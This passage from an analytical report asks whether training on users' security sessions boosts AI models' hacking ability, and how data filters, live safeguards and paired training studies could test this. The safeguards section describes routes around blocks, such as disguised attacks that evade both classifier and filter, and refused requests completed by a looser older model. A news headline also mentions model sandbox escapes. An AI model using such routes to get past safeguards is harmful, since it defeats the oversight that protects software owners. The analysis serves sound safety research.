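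The 1,000 remaining sessions may not be enough to teach a model to attack, even though CTF-Dojo produced a clear gain with 486 traces. CTF-Dojo used successful attempts at prepared challenges and trained a fairly weak model on them with nothing else mixed in. The developer's 1,000 sessions would include failures and routine scanning, and would be spread among 931,000 other sessions. If only one in ten contained something useful, the model would have about 100 useful examples.

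The missed sessions wouldn't be a random sample either. Many would be borderline cases that resemble debugging and contain little offensive skill. Others might use techniques so unusual that the classifier had no similar examples to learn from, and those could be the most valuable sessions in the collection. The count of 1,000 doesn't measure how much offensive skill the missed sessions contain.

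Checking the filter by random sampling would take a lot of reading. Only about one in 930 of the kept sessions is offensive, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would expect to find about one. A developer would do better to have a second, different classifier pick out suspicious sessions for people to read, though it might miss some of the same sessions as the first.

### Experiments with biology and medicine

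The best-known test of this approach comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, removing text related to biological threats from the data for some of them. They then tested the models with questions on dual-use biology, as a harmless proxy for testing knowledge of weapons.

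Their filter had two stages. An AI model first compiled a list of key terms from 24,453 relevant papers, and the filter let through any document that contained fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90 per cent of the documents with little computation. A ModernBERT classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, then scored the rest. The whole process used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

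O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter filter that removed every document the keyword list caught, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in a final training phase with more specialised text. Using the classifier in that final phase reduced the share removed to 4.96 per cent.

Filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without being able to compare it with the others. The team found no loss of ability outside biology. The filtered models' ignorance also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. Earlier methods, applied after pretraining, had withstood less than a tenth as much.

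That durability may not come only from the missing information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rescaled some of the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model's weights without changing its outputs. The rescaled model then relearned the biology more slowly than the filtered model, although nobody had removed any data. How quickly a model recovers a skill therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged. The paper also points out that safe data can support a harmful task even if a filter has removed every harmful example.

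Later work made the filters more precise. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) shows that filtering individual tokens reduced a model's medical knowledge as much as dropping whole documents did, with less harm to its other abilities. The largest filtered models were about as good with medical text as unfiltered models trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering could also work with inaccurate labels if pretraining was long enough.

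Those models were small, with at most 1.8 billion parameters according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which also notes that filtering reduced medical performance more in the larger ones. If that trend continued, a leading developer would get more from a filter than these experiments suggest.

With token-level filtering, a developer could mask the commands that carry out an attack and still train on the rest of a security session, including the fix. But, as with the CAI prompts, a single line often doesn't show whether the user had permission.

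### Why hacking may be harder to filter

O'Brien's filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. This weakness of filtering matters more in hacking than in biology, because an attacker's model can read the target's code, search for documentation and run the program to see what happens. The model needs the skill to use this information, which a coding assistant learns from its everyday work. O'Brien and colleagues also think filtering removes knowledge better than it changes behaviour, and much of hacking is a way of working in which the attacker forms a guess, tests it and tries again.

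In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) included cybersecurity among the subjects they removed. They trained models with 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four special subjects: cybersecurity, virology, nuclear physics and code in the programming language Lisp.

The study measured how much a filtered model still knew about each subject by comparing it with a model trained on all the data. If the filtered model predicts the text of security papers as well as the full model did 60 per cent of the way through training, its score is 0.6. A score of 1 means that filtering removed nothing measurable.

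To imitate imperfect labelling, Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment with only half the data labelled and treated the rest as ordinary text. The filtered models then scored 0.85 on average for the subjects that filtering was meant to remove. This suggests that missed sessions could undermine filtering, though a filter that misses half its targets is much worse than the 95 per cent filter in the example.

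Their alternative, GRAM, did better. It adds a small removable module to the model for each special subject. Training on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes changes the shared weights. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned about the subject. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60. Roland's team thinks that once a module has specialised, it also stores much of what the model learns from unlabelled text on the same subject.

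The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But the security data consisted of research papers, and the score measured how well the model predicted other such papers. A model could get worse at that and still be able to break into a server. Roland and colleagues also warn that there may be no method that cleanly separates two skills that overlap a lot. *DETER* (2026) similarly argues that filtering generally leaves text that still teaches some of the unwanted subject, and that removing more text further weakens both the unwanted and the wanted ability.

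Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rare case of a developer filtering offensive material out of a large coding model's training data. The company excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and attackers' methods, but still judged Beam competent at offensive work, within clear limits. That skill may have come from Beam's size (501 billion parameters) and its focus on programming and agent tasks. The company did not train an unfiltered version of Beam for comparison, so the filter could have reduced Beam's offensive skill a great deal or hardly at all.

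Removing offensive skill after training faces the same problem. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to do badly on questions about offensive security while still answering general computing questions well. This shows that the two kinds of knowledge can be separated when a model answers questions, but hacking tasks require it to take actions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), researchers can't yet certify that a method has removed knowledge from a model rather than concealed it.

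### Claude Opus 4.7 and later models

In April 2026 Anthropic said that while training Claude Opus 4.7 it had experimented with "efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It wanted the model's hacking skills to improve less than its other skills. The company did not describe the method, which could have been, for example, filtering data or penalising successful attacks. Its list of training sources for Opus 4.7 doesn't mention user data, so the experiment may not have involved users' sessions.

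The first scores are consistent with a selective reduction in cyber skill. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reported that Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, up from 53.4 per cent for Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, the score fell slightly, from 73.8 to 73.1 per cent. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also described the two models' cyber skill as similar.

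Opus 4.8 followed in May. The table gives results without live safeguards. For the last two tests, Anthropic compared the newer models with Sonnet 4.6 instead of Opus 4.6.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: known flaws reproduced at the first attempt | 73.8% | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench: average steps towards an exploit, out of 16 | – | 3.46 | 5.02 | 9.55 |
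| Firefox: attempts ending in a full exploit | – | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The drop from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 is too small to show a loss of skill. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, so 0.7 points is about 11 tasks, and chance alone gives each score a margin of error of roughly two points either way. The lack of a rise still needs explaining, because programming improved so much and Mythos Preview's 83.1 per cent shows that a higher score was possible.

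Anthropic's experiment may explain Opus 4.7's flat cyber score, but programming and hacking scores don't always move together. Opus 4.7 also fell from 83.7 to 79.3 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, even though Anthropic did not say it had tried to reduce that skill. To show that the experiment was the cause, Anthropic would need a version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

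The rise with Opus 4.8 is equally ambiguous. Anthropic says it avoided training that model on cyber tasks, which is different from trying to reduce the skill. The rise could partly be a recovery if Anthropic had dropped the earlier experiment; otherwise, general improvement must have outweighed the experiment's effect. The gain also did not extend to every test, since the models were about equal at finding and exploiting unknown flaws in open-source projects.

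Opus 5 is better evidence that leaving cyber tasks out of training has limits. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* states that Anthropic "intentionally avoided training" the model on them, yet its hacking skill improved substantially as it became generally more capable. The share of Firefox attempts that ended in a full exploit rose from 8.8 per cent with Opus 4.8 to 52.4 per cent with Opus 5. In tests by the AI Security Institute, an early version of Opus 5 took over the simulated company network The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, similar to Mythos 5's result.

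Opus 5 remained weaker at exploitation than at finding flaws. In the open-source test, Anthropic found that the model made progress on 79.4 per cent of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80 per cent, but produced only 4 complete exploits to Mythos 5's 13. The missing cyber training may not explain that gap, because Anthropic had also denied explicitly training Mythos Preview for these skills, and the Opus and Mythos models differ in many other ways. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 was substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests.

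### Live safeguards as a filter

A provider's live safeguards also affect what ends up in the training data. If they block a request for an exploit, the session contains the request and perhaps the steps that led to it, but no working exploit for a later model to imitate and no successful result for training to reward.

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic sorts risky requests into three groups. It blocks work that is almost always harmful, such as making computer worms, and work that has some legitimate uses but a high risk of damage, such as developing exploits. By default it allows more common dual-use work, such as looking for vulnerabilities. With safeguards on, the CyberGym score fell from 73.1 to 7.1 per cent for Opus 4.7 and from 78.8 to 1.0 per cent for Opus 4.8, and neither model made any progress towards a Firefox exploit.

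Opus 5 filters exchanges in two stages, much like the filters for pretraining data. A probe checks the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic lets any user look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to lack the source. Someone who connects Opus 5 to Ghidra and asks it to find a memory error in a compiled program should therefore be blocked. Ordinary users' completed sessions would then contain more code review and less reverse engineering.

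The block doesn't always end the session. Claude Code sends flagged requests to Opus 4.8 by default, and that model has looser rules for a few cyber tasks. Some work that Opus 5 refuses may therefore still appear in the logs as a completed session, with answers from the older model.

Live safeguards and a training filter can be very effective together if their errors are unrelated. Suppose users start 20,000 attacks, the safeguards stop 90 per cent, and the filter catches 95 per cent of the 2,000 that continue. Only 100 completed attacks remain in the training data. But an attack disguised well enough to get past the safeguards may also get past the filter. If the filter catches only half of the 2,000, then 1,000 remain, as many as in the first example, which had no live safeguards.

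Blocked sessions can still be useful for training, because a developer could turn one into a practice environment and run it with the safeguards off. A developer that wants to keep offensive skill out of its models would have to exclude these sessions from both its practice tasks and its training examples.

Vetted users are the main exception. Anthropic lifts some blocks for members of its Cyber Verification Program, so their exploits and penetration tests can run to completion. The stored data therefore contains fewer completed attacks than it would without safeguards, but a larger share of them come from professionals. Where the terms allow training on vetted users' sessions, a developer could filter them out without a classifier by excluding every session that ran with reduced safeguards. This rule would also catch techniques that no classifier recognises.

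### The cost to defenders

Defenders object that a filter strong enough to be effective would also make models worse at protecting software. Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that some users already found Fable 5's live safeguards too strict for coding and cybersecurity work. Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often. Users can apply for an exemption from a live block, but an exemption can't provide a skill that filtering kept the model from learning.

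The wrongly flagged sessions would also tend to be the ones defenders need. In the example, the filter removed 49,000 ordinary sessions, or 5 per cent of them. Suppose 50,000 of all the ordinary sessions involved tracing crashes to their causes, and the filter flagged 20,000 of these because they resembled attacks. The model would lose 40 per cent of its examples of that work but only about 3 per cent of the other ordinary sessions.

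O'Brien's team found that filtering caused no general loss of ability, but they tested subjects well away from the text they had removed. The result is less reassuring for security, where defence and attack use much of the same code. A better argument for filtering is that developers don't have to give everyone the same model. With GRAM, a developer could keep the security module for vetted defenders and switch it off for others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models consult a database of dual-use knowledge, which works because filtered models can still use the information they retrieve.

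Supporters can also argue that defenders would lose little, since Opus 5 became almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws even though it had no deliberate cyber training. But if general training restores the skills that filtering removes, attackers regain them too. Filtering therefore makes most sense for techniques that ordinary programming doesn't teach, such as getting past a particular browser's protections. Penetration testers also need those techniques, and would depend on the developer to offer a version of the model that still has them.

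## How the effect could be measured

A developer could measure the effect of security sessions by training one version of a model with them and one without, then comparing how well the two attack test systems. Outsiders don't have access to the sessions or the training system, so they can only compare finished models, which differ in many other ways. Either approach needs tests hard enough to challenge current models and large enough to reveal a small difference.

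### What to compare

Let D be all the data that goes into a model, S the security sessions within it, and C the model's offensive capability, such as the percentage of exploitation tasks it completes. The counterfactual effect of the sessions is

C(D) − C(D without S)

If the model solves 50 per cent of the tasks with S and 44 per cent without it, the effect is 6 percentage points.

Some of those points may have nothing to do with security, because removing S also gives the model less practice at coding, using tools and working through long tasks. To measure this general loss, the developer can train a third version without R, a set of ordinary coding sessions that matches S in tokens, session length and success rate. If this version solved 47 per cent, the general loss would account for 3 of the points, and the other 3 would be specific to security sessions. If it solved only 44 per cent,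 security sessions would have contributed no more than ordinary coding sessions.

The full 6-point effect is relevant to an analyst deciding whether to opt out, because opting out withholds the whole session, while a developer deciding whether to filter security sessions specifically needs the 3-point figure.

Removing S means removing the logs and everything derived from them. The developer may have turned some sessions into practice tasks, trained a reward model on their ratings, or generated synthetic data with an older model that had learned from them. If any of this material remains, the version "without S" still learns from S, and the measured effect will be too small. Security sessions that the classifier missed cause the same error.

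Both versions also need testing without refusals. Anthropic already makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards and would suit this purpose.

### Paired training runs

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran paired experiments on grammar and facts. They trained small GPT-2 models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models from the same starting weights without the sentences that showed a particular feature. One feature was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. The largest model trained on the full data preferred the correct sentence in 86 per cent of test pairs. The matching model trained without those sentences did so in 54 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

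Facts were much harder to remove. The team took out the Wikipedia sentences it could find that linked the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, but accuracy fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The model also got some facts right that it had got wrong before the removal. For example, taking out the Warsaw sentences made it less likely to name Warsaw instead of Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

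Offensive skill could follow either pattern. A model might lose a trick for one browser once the sessions that showed it are removed. Its skill at tracing crashes might barely change, because it can learn that from so much other data. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald in which models still learned an unusual kind of phrase from related ones after every direct example was removed.

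Training a leading model from scratch twice would be very expensive. If S enters only during fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, the developer can save the model just before that point and train both versions from there. This doesn't work for sessions used in pretraining, which probably include much of Cursor's data for Grok 4.5. Small models take little compute to retrain. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, but models as small as theirs couldn't attempt a serious exploit.

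Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. Suppose the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2 × √2), so one pair can't establish an effect of 3 points. The developer has to train more pairs, because adding test tasks doesn't reduce the variation between runs. Sindlinger's team used one random seed, and their smallest model scored 3.6 points higher on one grammatical feature after the relevant sentences were removed from the training data, which may have been chance.

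### Varying the dose

A developer can learn more by training versions with 0, 1, 10 and 100 per cent of S, adding ordinary coding sessions to keep the total training the same. A steady rise across four versions is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference, and the shape of the rise matters in practice. The scores below are invented.

| Share of S included | Score if a little is enough | Score if it takes a lot |
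|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 40 |
| 1% | 44 | 40 |
| 10% | 47 | 41 |
| 100% | 48 | 48 |

In the middle column, the first 1 per cent of the sessions provides half of the gain from S. A filter that removed 99 per cent of the sessions would therefore still leave half of the gain, and if one analyst in ten opted out, the gain would barely change. In the right-hand column, the same filter would remove nearly all of the gain.

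The developer would need several random samples at the 1 per cent level, because the result could depend on which useful sessions each sample included. In the earlier dilution example, 1 per cent of the 20,000 security sessions is 200, of which about 20 contain a useful technique. To test a filter, the developer should train on the sessions that got through it, since they won't be a random sample.

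### Data attribution

Data attribution tries to avoid retraining by estimating, from the finished model, which training examples mattered. A common method uses influence functions. For a training example z and a test example z′, the score is

Influence(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the model's error on an example.
- ∇L(z) and ∇L(z′) are the gradients of that error for the two examples.
- H, the Hessian, describes how those gradients change as the weights change, averaged over the training data. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
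- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.

A positive score means that removing z would probably increase the error on z′, so z was helpful. With n training examples, the increase is roughly the score divided by n. For a toy model with one weight, gradients of 0.6 and 0.5, and a Hessian of 2, the score is 0.15. With 1,000 training examples, removing z would increase the error by about 0.00015.

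For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have 70 billion rows and as many columns, far too many to compute. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, use an approximation:

Influence(z, z′) ≈ g(z′)ᵀ (GᵀG + λI)⁻¹ g(z)

Here g is a compressed gradient, G is a table of the compressed gradients of all the training examples, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and λ is a positive number that keeps the calculation stable. Simplifying the stored gradients further reduced storage by a factor of up to 20 compared with an earlier method. The approach has been applied to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, so a provider could probably use it on a large set of user sessions. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a method that needs less computation and only requires running the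 model forwards, and warns that attribution through smaller stand-in models can be unreliable.

The scores are known to fail in some cases. The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, but developers rarely train large models that far. The effect of removing one example can also be smaller than the random variation between training runs. Scoring examples one at a time can also miss their combined effect. If two sessions teach the same trick, the model might lose the skill only when both are removed.

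Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores on features that their paired runs had traced to particular sentences. For each test, they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences. With the largest model and the best method, 86 per cent of those sentences had the right feature for one grammatical pattern, but only 30 per cent had it for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". A standard keyword search found the reflexive pronouns every time. For facts from Wikipedia, at best 26 per cent of the sentences had the right feature. Many of the others only mentioned the answer, and some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

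A security trace might get a high influence score because it contains the same commands as the test exploit, even if it taught the model nothing about writing one. Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) explain in *Concept Influence* that scores based on single test examples can favour similar wording over similar meaning. They propose measuring influence on a concept represented inside the model. This method might suit a broad skill such as exploiting memory errors, if a developer could find a reliable internal representation of that skill.

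Attribution is more useful for choosing what to remove in a paired run than for measuring the effect. In another experiment that Sindlinger's team cites, Dai and colleagues removed the sentences with the highest attribution scores among those a grammar filter had missed, and accuracy fell more than when they removed a random set of the same size. A developer could run the same test on sessions its classifier had labelled as ordinary debugging. If removing the highest-scoring sessions weakened the model's exploits, that would be direct evidence that general programming sessions add to offensive skill.

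### Techniques found only in the sessions

Another test would use techniques that appear in S and nowhere else in D. The developer would write new tasks that require those techniques, and equally difficult tasks that require techniques missing from D. If training on S improved the model's scores much more on the first group than on the second, the sessions would be the likely cause. It would be hard to confirm that a technique appears nowhere else in D, since a public write-up might describe it in different words. A model can also work out an unpublished technique on its own, as Mythos Preview seems to have done with its V8 exploit.

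Invented techniques would avoid both problems. A developer's staff could design 20 fictional file formats, each with its own hidden weakness, and record sessions in which an expert guides a model to it. They would choose 10 formats at random, add those sessions to the training data and leave out the rest. Then they would test the finished model on new files in all 20 formats. If the sessions taught the model nothing, the chance that it would score higher on every included format than on every excluded one is 1 in 184,756.

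This test needs only one training run, which could be the one that produces the real product. The techniques would be useless against real software. The test would show whether the company's training teaches a model an expert's method, but not how much skill real sessions add, because many of them contain techniques the model could learn elsewhere.

Outsiders could run a similar test by working on invented formats in accounts that allow training, then checking whether later models can handle those formats. A clear success would be striking evidence of the effect, but a failure would be weak evidence against it, because the provider might never have selected those few sessions for training.

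### Before and after a policy change

Outsiders could also compare models from before and after a provider changed its policy. Anthropic's new rules for personal accounts took full effect in October 2025, and GitHub's for Copilot in April 2026.

The effect is hard to measure mainly because models improve quickly anyway. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated, it grows about 2.4 times in six months without any change in policy. A further 10 per cent gain from user sessions would look the same as releasing the model about 20 days later.

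The dates also don't neatly separate models trained on user data from models trained without it. Anthropic listed user data for models released months before October 2025, listed none for several models in spring 2026, and then listed it again. Its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the same training sources as the card for Mythos Preview and doesn't mention user data, but the company's Transparency Hub lists user data for both 5.1 models. An outsider therefore can't conclude that a model was trained without user data just because its system card doesn't mention any.

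Comparing the provider with a competitor that didn't change its policy would remove some of the general trend, but companies don't improve at the same pace. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the cyber trend and Mythos Preview about 7. Skill can also change a lot between two versions of one model even when neither policy date falls between them, as it did with Mythos Preview.

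### Cyber skill beyond what coding predicts

A more refined approach tests whether a model is better at hacking than its coding ability would suggest. An outsider fits a line through earlier models' coding and cyber scores, uses it to predict the new model's cyber score, and examines the residual (the actual score minus the predicted one). In an invented example with four earlier models, the line is cyber score = 0.6 × coding score.

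| Model | Coding score | Actual cyber score | Predicted cyber score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model 1 | 40 | 25 | 24 | +1 |
| Earlier model 2 | 50 | 29 | 30 | −1 |
| Earlier model 3 | 60 | 35 | 36 | −1 |
| Earlier model 4 | 70 | 43 | 42 | +1 |
| New model | 80 | 56 | 48 | +8 |

Those 8 points could reflect error in the line's prediction rather than an effect of users' security sessions, because the line is fitted to only four models and the new one lies beyond their range. The 95 per cent prediction interval for its cyber score is about 38 to 58, so 56 is not clearly unusual, even though every earlier model was within a point of the line.

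More data might narrow that interval and show that the 8-point difference is real, but its cause would still be unknown because the two explanations below fit equally well.

| Contribution to the residual | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 0 | +3 |
| New training methods | 0 | +4 |
| Better agent software | 0 | +2 |
| Security sessions | +8 | −1 |
| Total | +8 | +8 |

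A larger model may make fewer mistakes at each step, which helps with long exploits more than with short coding tasks. New training methods could include practice on purpose-built security challenges. Agent software can have a larger effect than either, since changing it alone more than doubled alias2-mini's score. In explanation B, the security sessions slightly harmed the model, perhaps because it learned bad habits from them.

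The method can also miss a real effect. If training on users' ordinary programming sessions improves coding and hacking together, the new model stays on the line and its residual is zero, even though usage data made it better at attacking software.

Anthropic's figures show that a residual can be misleading. The company's general capability index puts Opus 5 at 160.7 and Mythos 5 at 159.5, with confidence intervals that almost completely overlap. Yet Mythos 5 produced a full Firefox exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts, compared with 52.4 per cent for Opus 5. Mythos 5 therefore has a much larger residual, but of the two models, the Transparency Hub lists user data only for Opus 5. A large residual can thus appear in a model with no disclosed user data. This doesn't show that user data is harmless, because the two models probably differ in size and training methods.

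Outside testers may not be measuring the model they chose. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a request, most interfaces send it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the safeguards were triggered so consistently on its cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Someone testing Fable 5.1's cyber skills through an ordinary account would therefore mostly be measuring Opus 4.8, which was released that May.

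### Tests that still separate strong models

A test can't reveal a difference between two versions of a model if both solve nearly every task. Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench, meaning its score was about as high as the test allows. The table gives the state of the main tests, based mostly on Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

| Test | Size | Result | Room to show a difference |
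|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 capture-the-flag tasks | Essentially saturated by Mythos Preview | No |
| CyberGym | 1,507 known flaws to reproduce | Anthropic dropped it as saturated | No |
| Firefox 147 | 250 attempts at an exploit | 245 full exploits | Almost none |
| OSS-Fuzz | About 830 entry points in 228 projects | Some progress on 78.7% of attempts; top grade on 17 targets | For exploitation |
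| ExploitBench | 41 flaws in V8 | 222 full exploits in 410 attempts | Yes |
| ExploitGym | 869 known flaws to exploit | More successes than Mythos 5 | Yes |

ExploitBench and ExploitGym are the most suitable tests for a current model. ExploitBench gives credit for each of 16 steps, so it can measure progress short of a full exploit. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps in uninterrupted attempts and 12.61 when the agent software prompted it to continue after stopping early. A small change in the software can therefore look like a change in skill, so both versions of a model need to be tested with identical software.

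ExploitGym has far more tasks and covers ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. Its makers told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws allow the required kind of attack in the default set-up, so a perfect model would score around 65 per cent. Anthropic had each model judge whether its own exploits used the intended flaw. A paired study should instead use the same judge for both versions, because otherwise a difference in judging could be mistaken for a difference in hacking skill.

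Good tests of how well models find flaws are scarcer. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. On OSS-Fuzz, Mythos 5.1 made some progress about as often as Mythos 5 and Opus 5, though it reached the top exploitation grade on more targets. The shortage of tests matters because finding the cause of a crash is one of the skills users' programming sessions seem most likely to teach.

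Difficult tests soon become too easy for the best models. Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark difficult enough for Mythos Preview when it released the model in April, and ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared soon afterwards. The AI Security Institute warned that simulated networks without defenders would stop distinguishing between the best models, and even its hardest range can no longer distinguish between OpenAI's two Astra models. Anthropic announced new versions of its models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding vulnerabilities, so the results in the table may already understate what Anthropic's best model can do. Older tests remain useful for smaller models, as Cybench was in the Cyber-Zero experiments.

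The developer also has to remove any sessions in S that involve the test tasks. Security users often practise on public challenges, and a model trained on the solutions could repeat them. Both versions need the same token limit, since the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens per attempt. Recording how many tokens each success takes would show whether the sessions made the model faster at attacks it could already complete.

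### How many tasks a study needs

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 per cent power, while accepting a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If two models each solve about half of n independent tasks, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

2.8 × √(0.5 / n)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84, for 80 per cent power. The smallest difference between the models that a study could reliably detect is about 31 points with 40 tasks, 9 points with 500 tasks, and 2 points with 9,800 tasks. At this success rate, a 40-task study would detect an 11-point gain, like the one from the Cyber-Zero traces, only about one time in six.

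Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the role of luck, because tasks that both solve or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. If the versions disagree on 20 per cent of tasks, 0.2 replaces 0.5 in the formula. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces it further.

| Design | Detectable difference, 40 tasks | Detectable difference, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
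| Independent results, one attempt per task | 31.3 points | 8.9 points |
| Same tasks, one attempt, 20% disagreement | 19.8 points | 5.6 points |
| Same tasks, five attempts, otherwise as above | 8.9 points | 2.5 points |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the disagreements are pure luck and that the sessions help equally with every task. Security sessions might help a lot with a few tasks and not at all with the rest. If the true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, testing 40 tasks leaves a standard error of about 3 points, no matter how often each task is repeated. Testing 500 tasks reduces that error to less than 1 point. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from one program, so even a precise result might not apply to other software.

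### The smallest study that would settle it

A provider that adds user sessions only after pretraining could measure the effect in one model with 20 training runs. It would save the model just before adding the user data and train ten pairs of versions from that point. In each pair, one version would omit S and the other would omit R, the matching set of ordinary coding sessions. Each version would then attempt the same 500 ExploitGym tasks once, without refusals and with the same agent software, token limit and judge, for a total of 10,000 attempts.

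Suppose that scores vary by 2 points between training runs, as before, and that the versions' results differ on 20 per cent of tasks by chance alone. This study would then have 80 per cent power to detect a difference of about 3.5 points. Five attempts per task would lower the detectable difference only to about 3 points and would require 50,000 attempts. Extra attempts would not make up for halving the number of pairs. With five pairs and five attempts per task, the study could detect only differences of about 5 points.

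The provider should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, perhaps 5 points. The 95 per cent margin of error would be about 2.5 points either way, so if the versions without S and without R scored the same on average, the provider could rule out a 5-point effect on those tasks. If the versions without S scored 8 points lower, the effect would probably be between 5.5 and 10.5 points, and the provider would have good reason to filter security sessions or test for cyber risk each time it trained on new ones.

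Ten more runs, with synthetic coding sessions replacing all user sessions, would also help measure what ordinary programming sessions contribute. A provider that uses sessions in pretraining would have to train smaller models from scratch, and the results might not hold for its largest model. In either case, an outside body could keep the test tasks secret and fix the analysis in advance. The provider could then publish the difference, its margin of error and the number of sessions removed, without releasing anyone's work.
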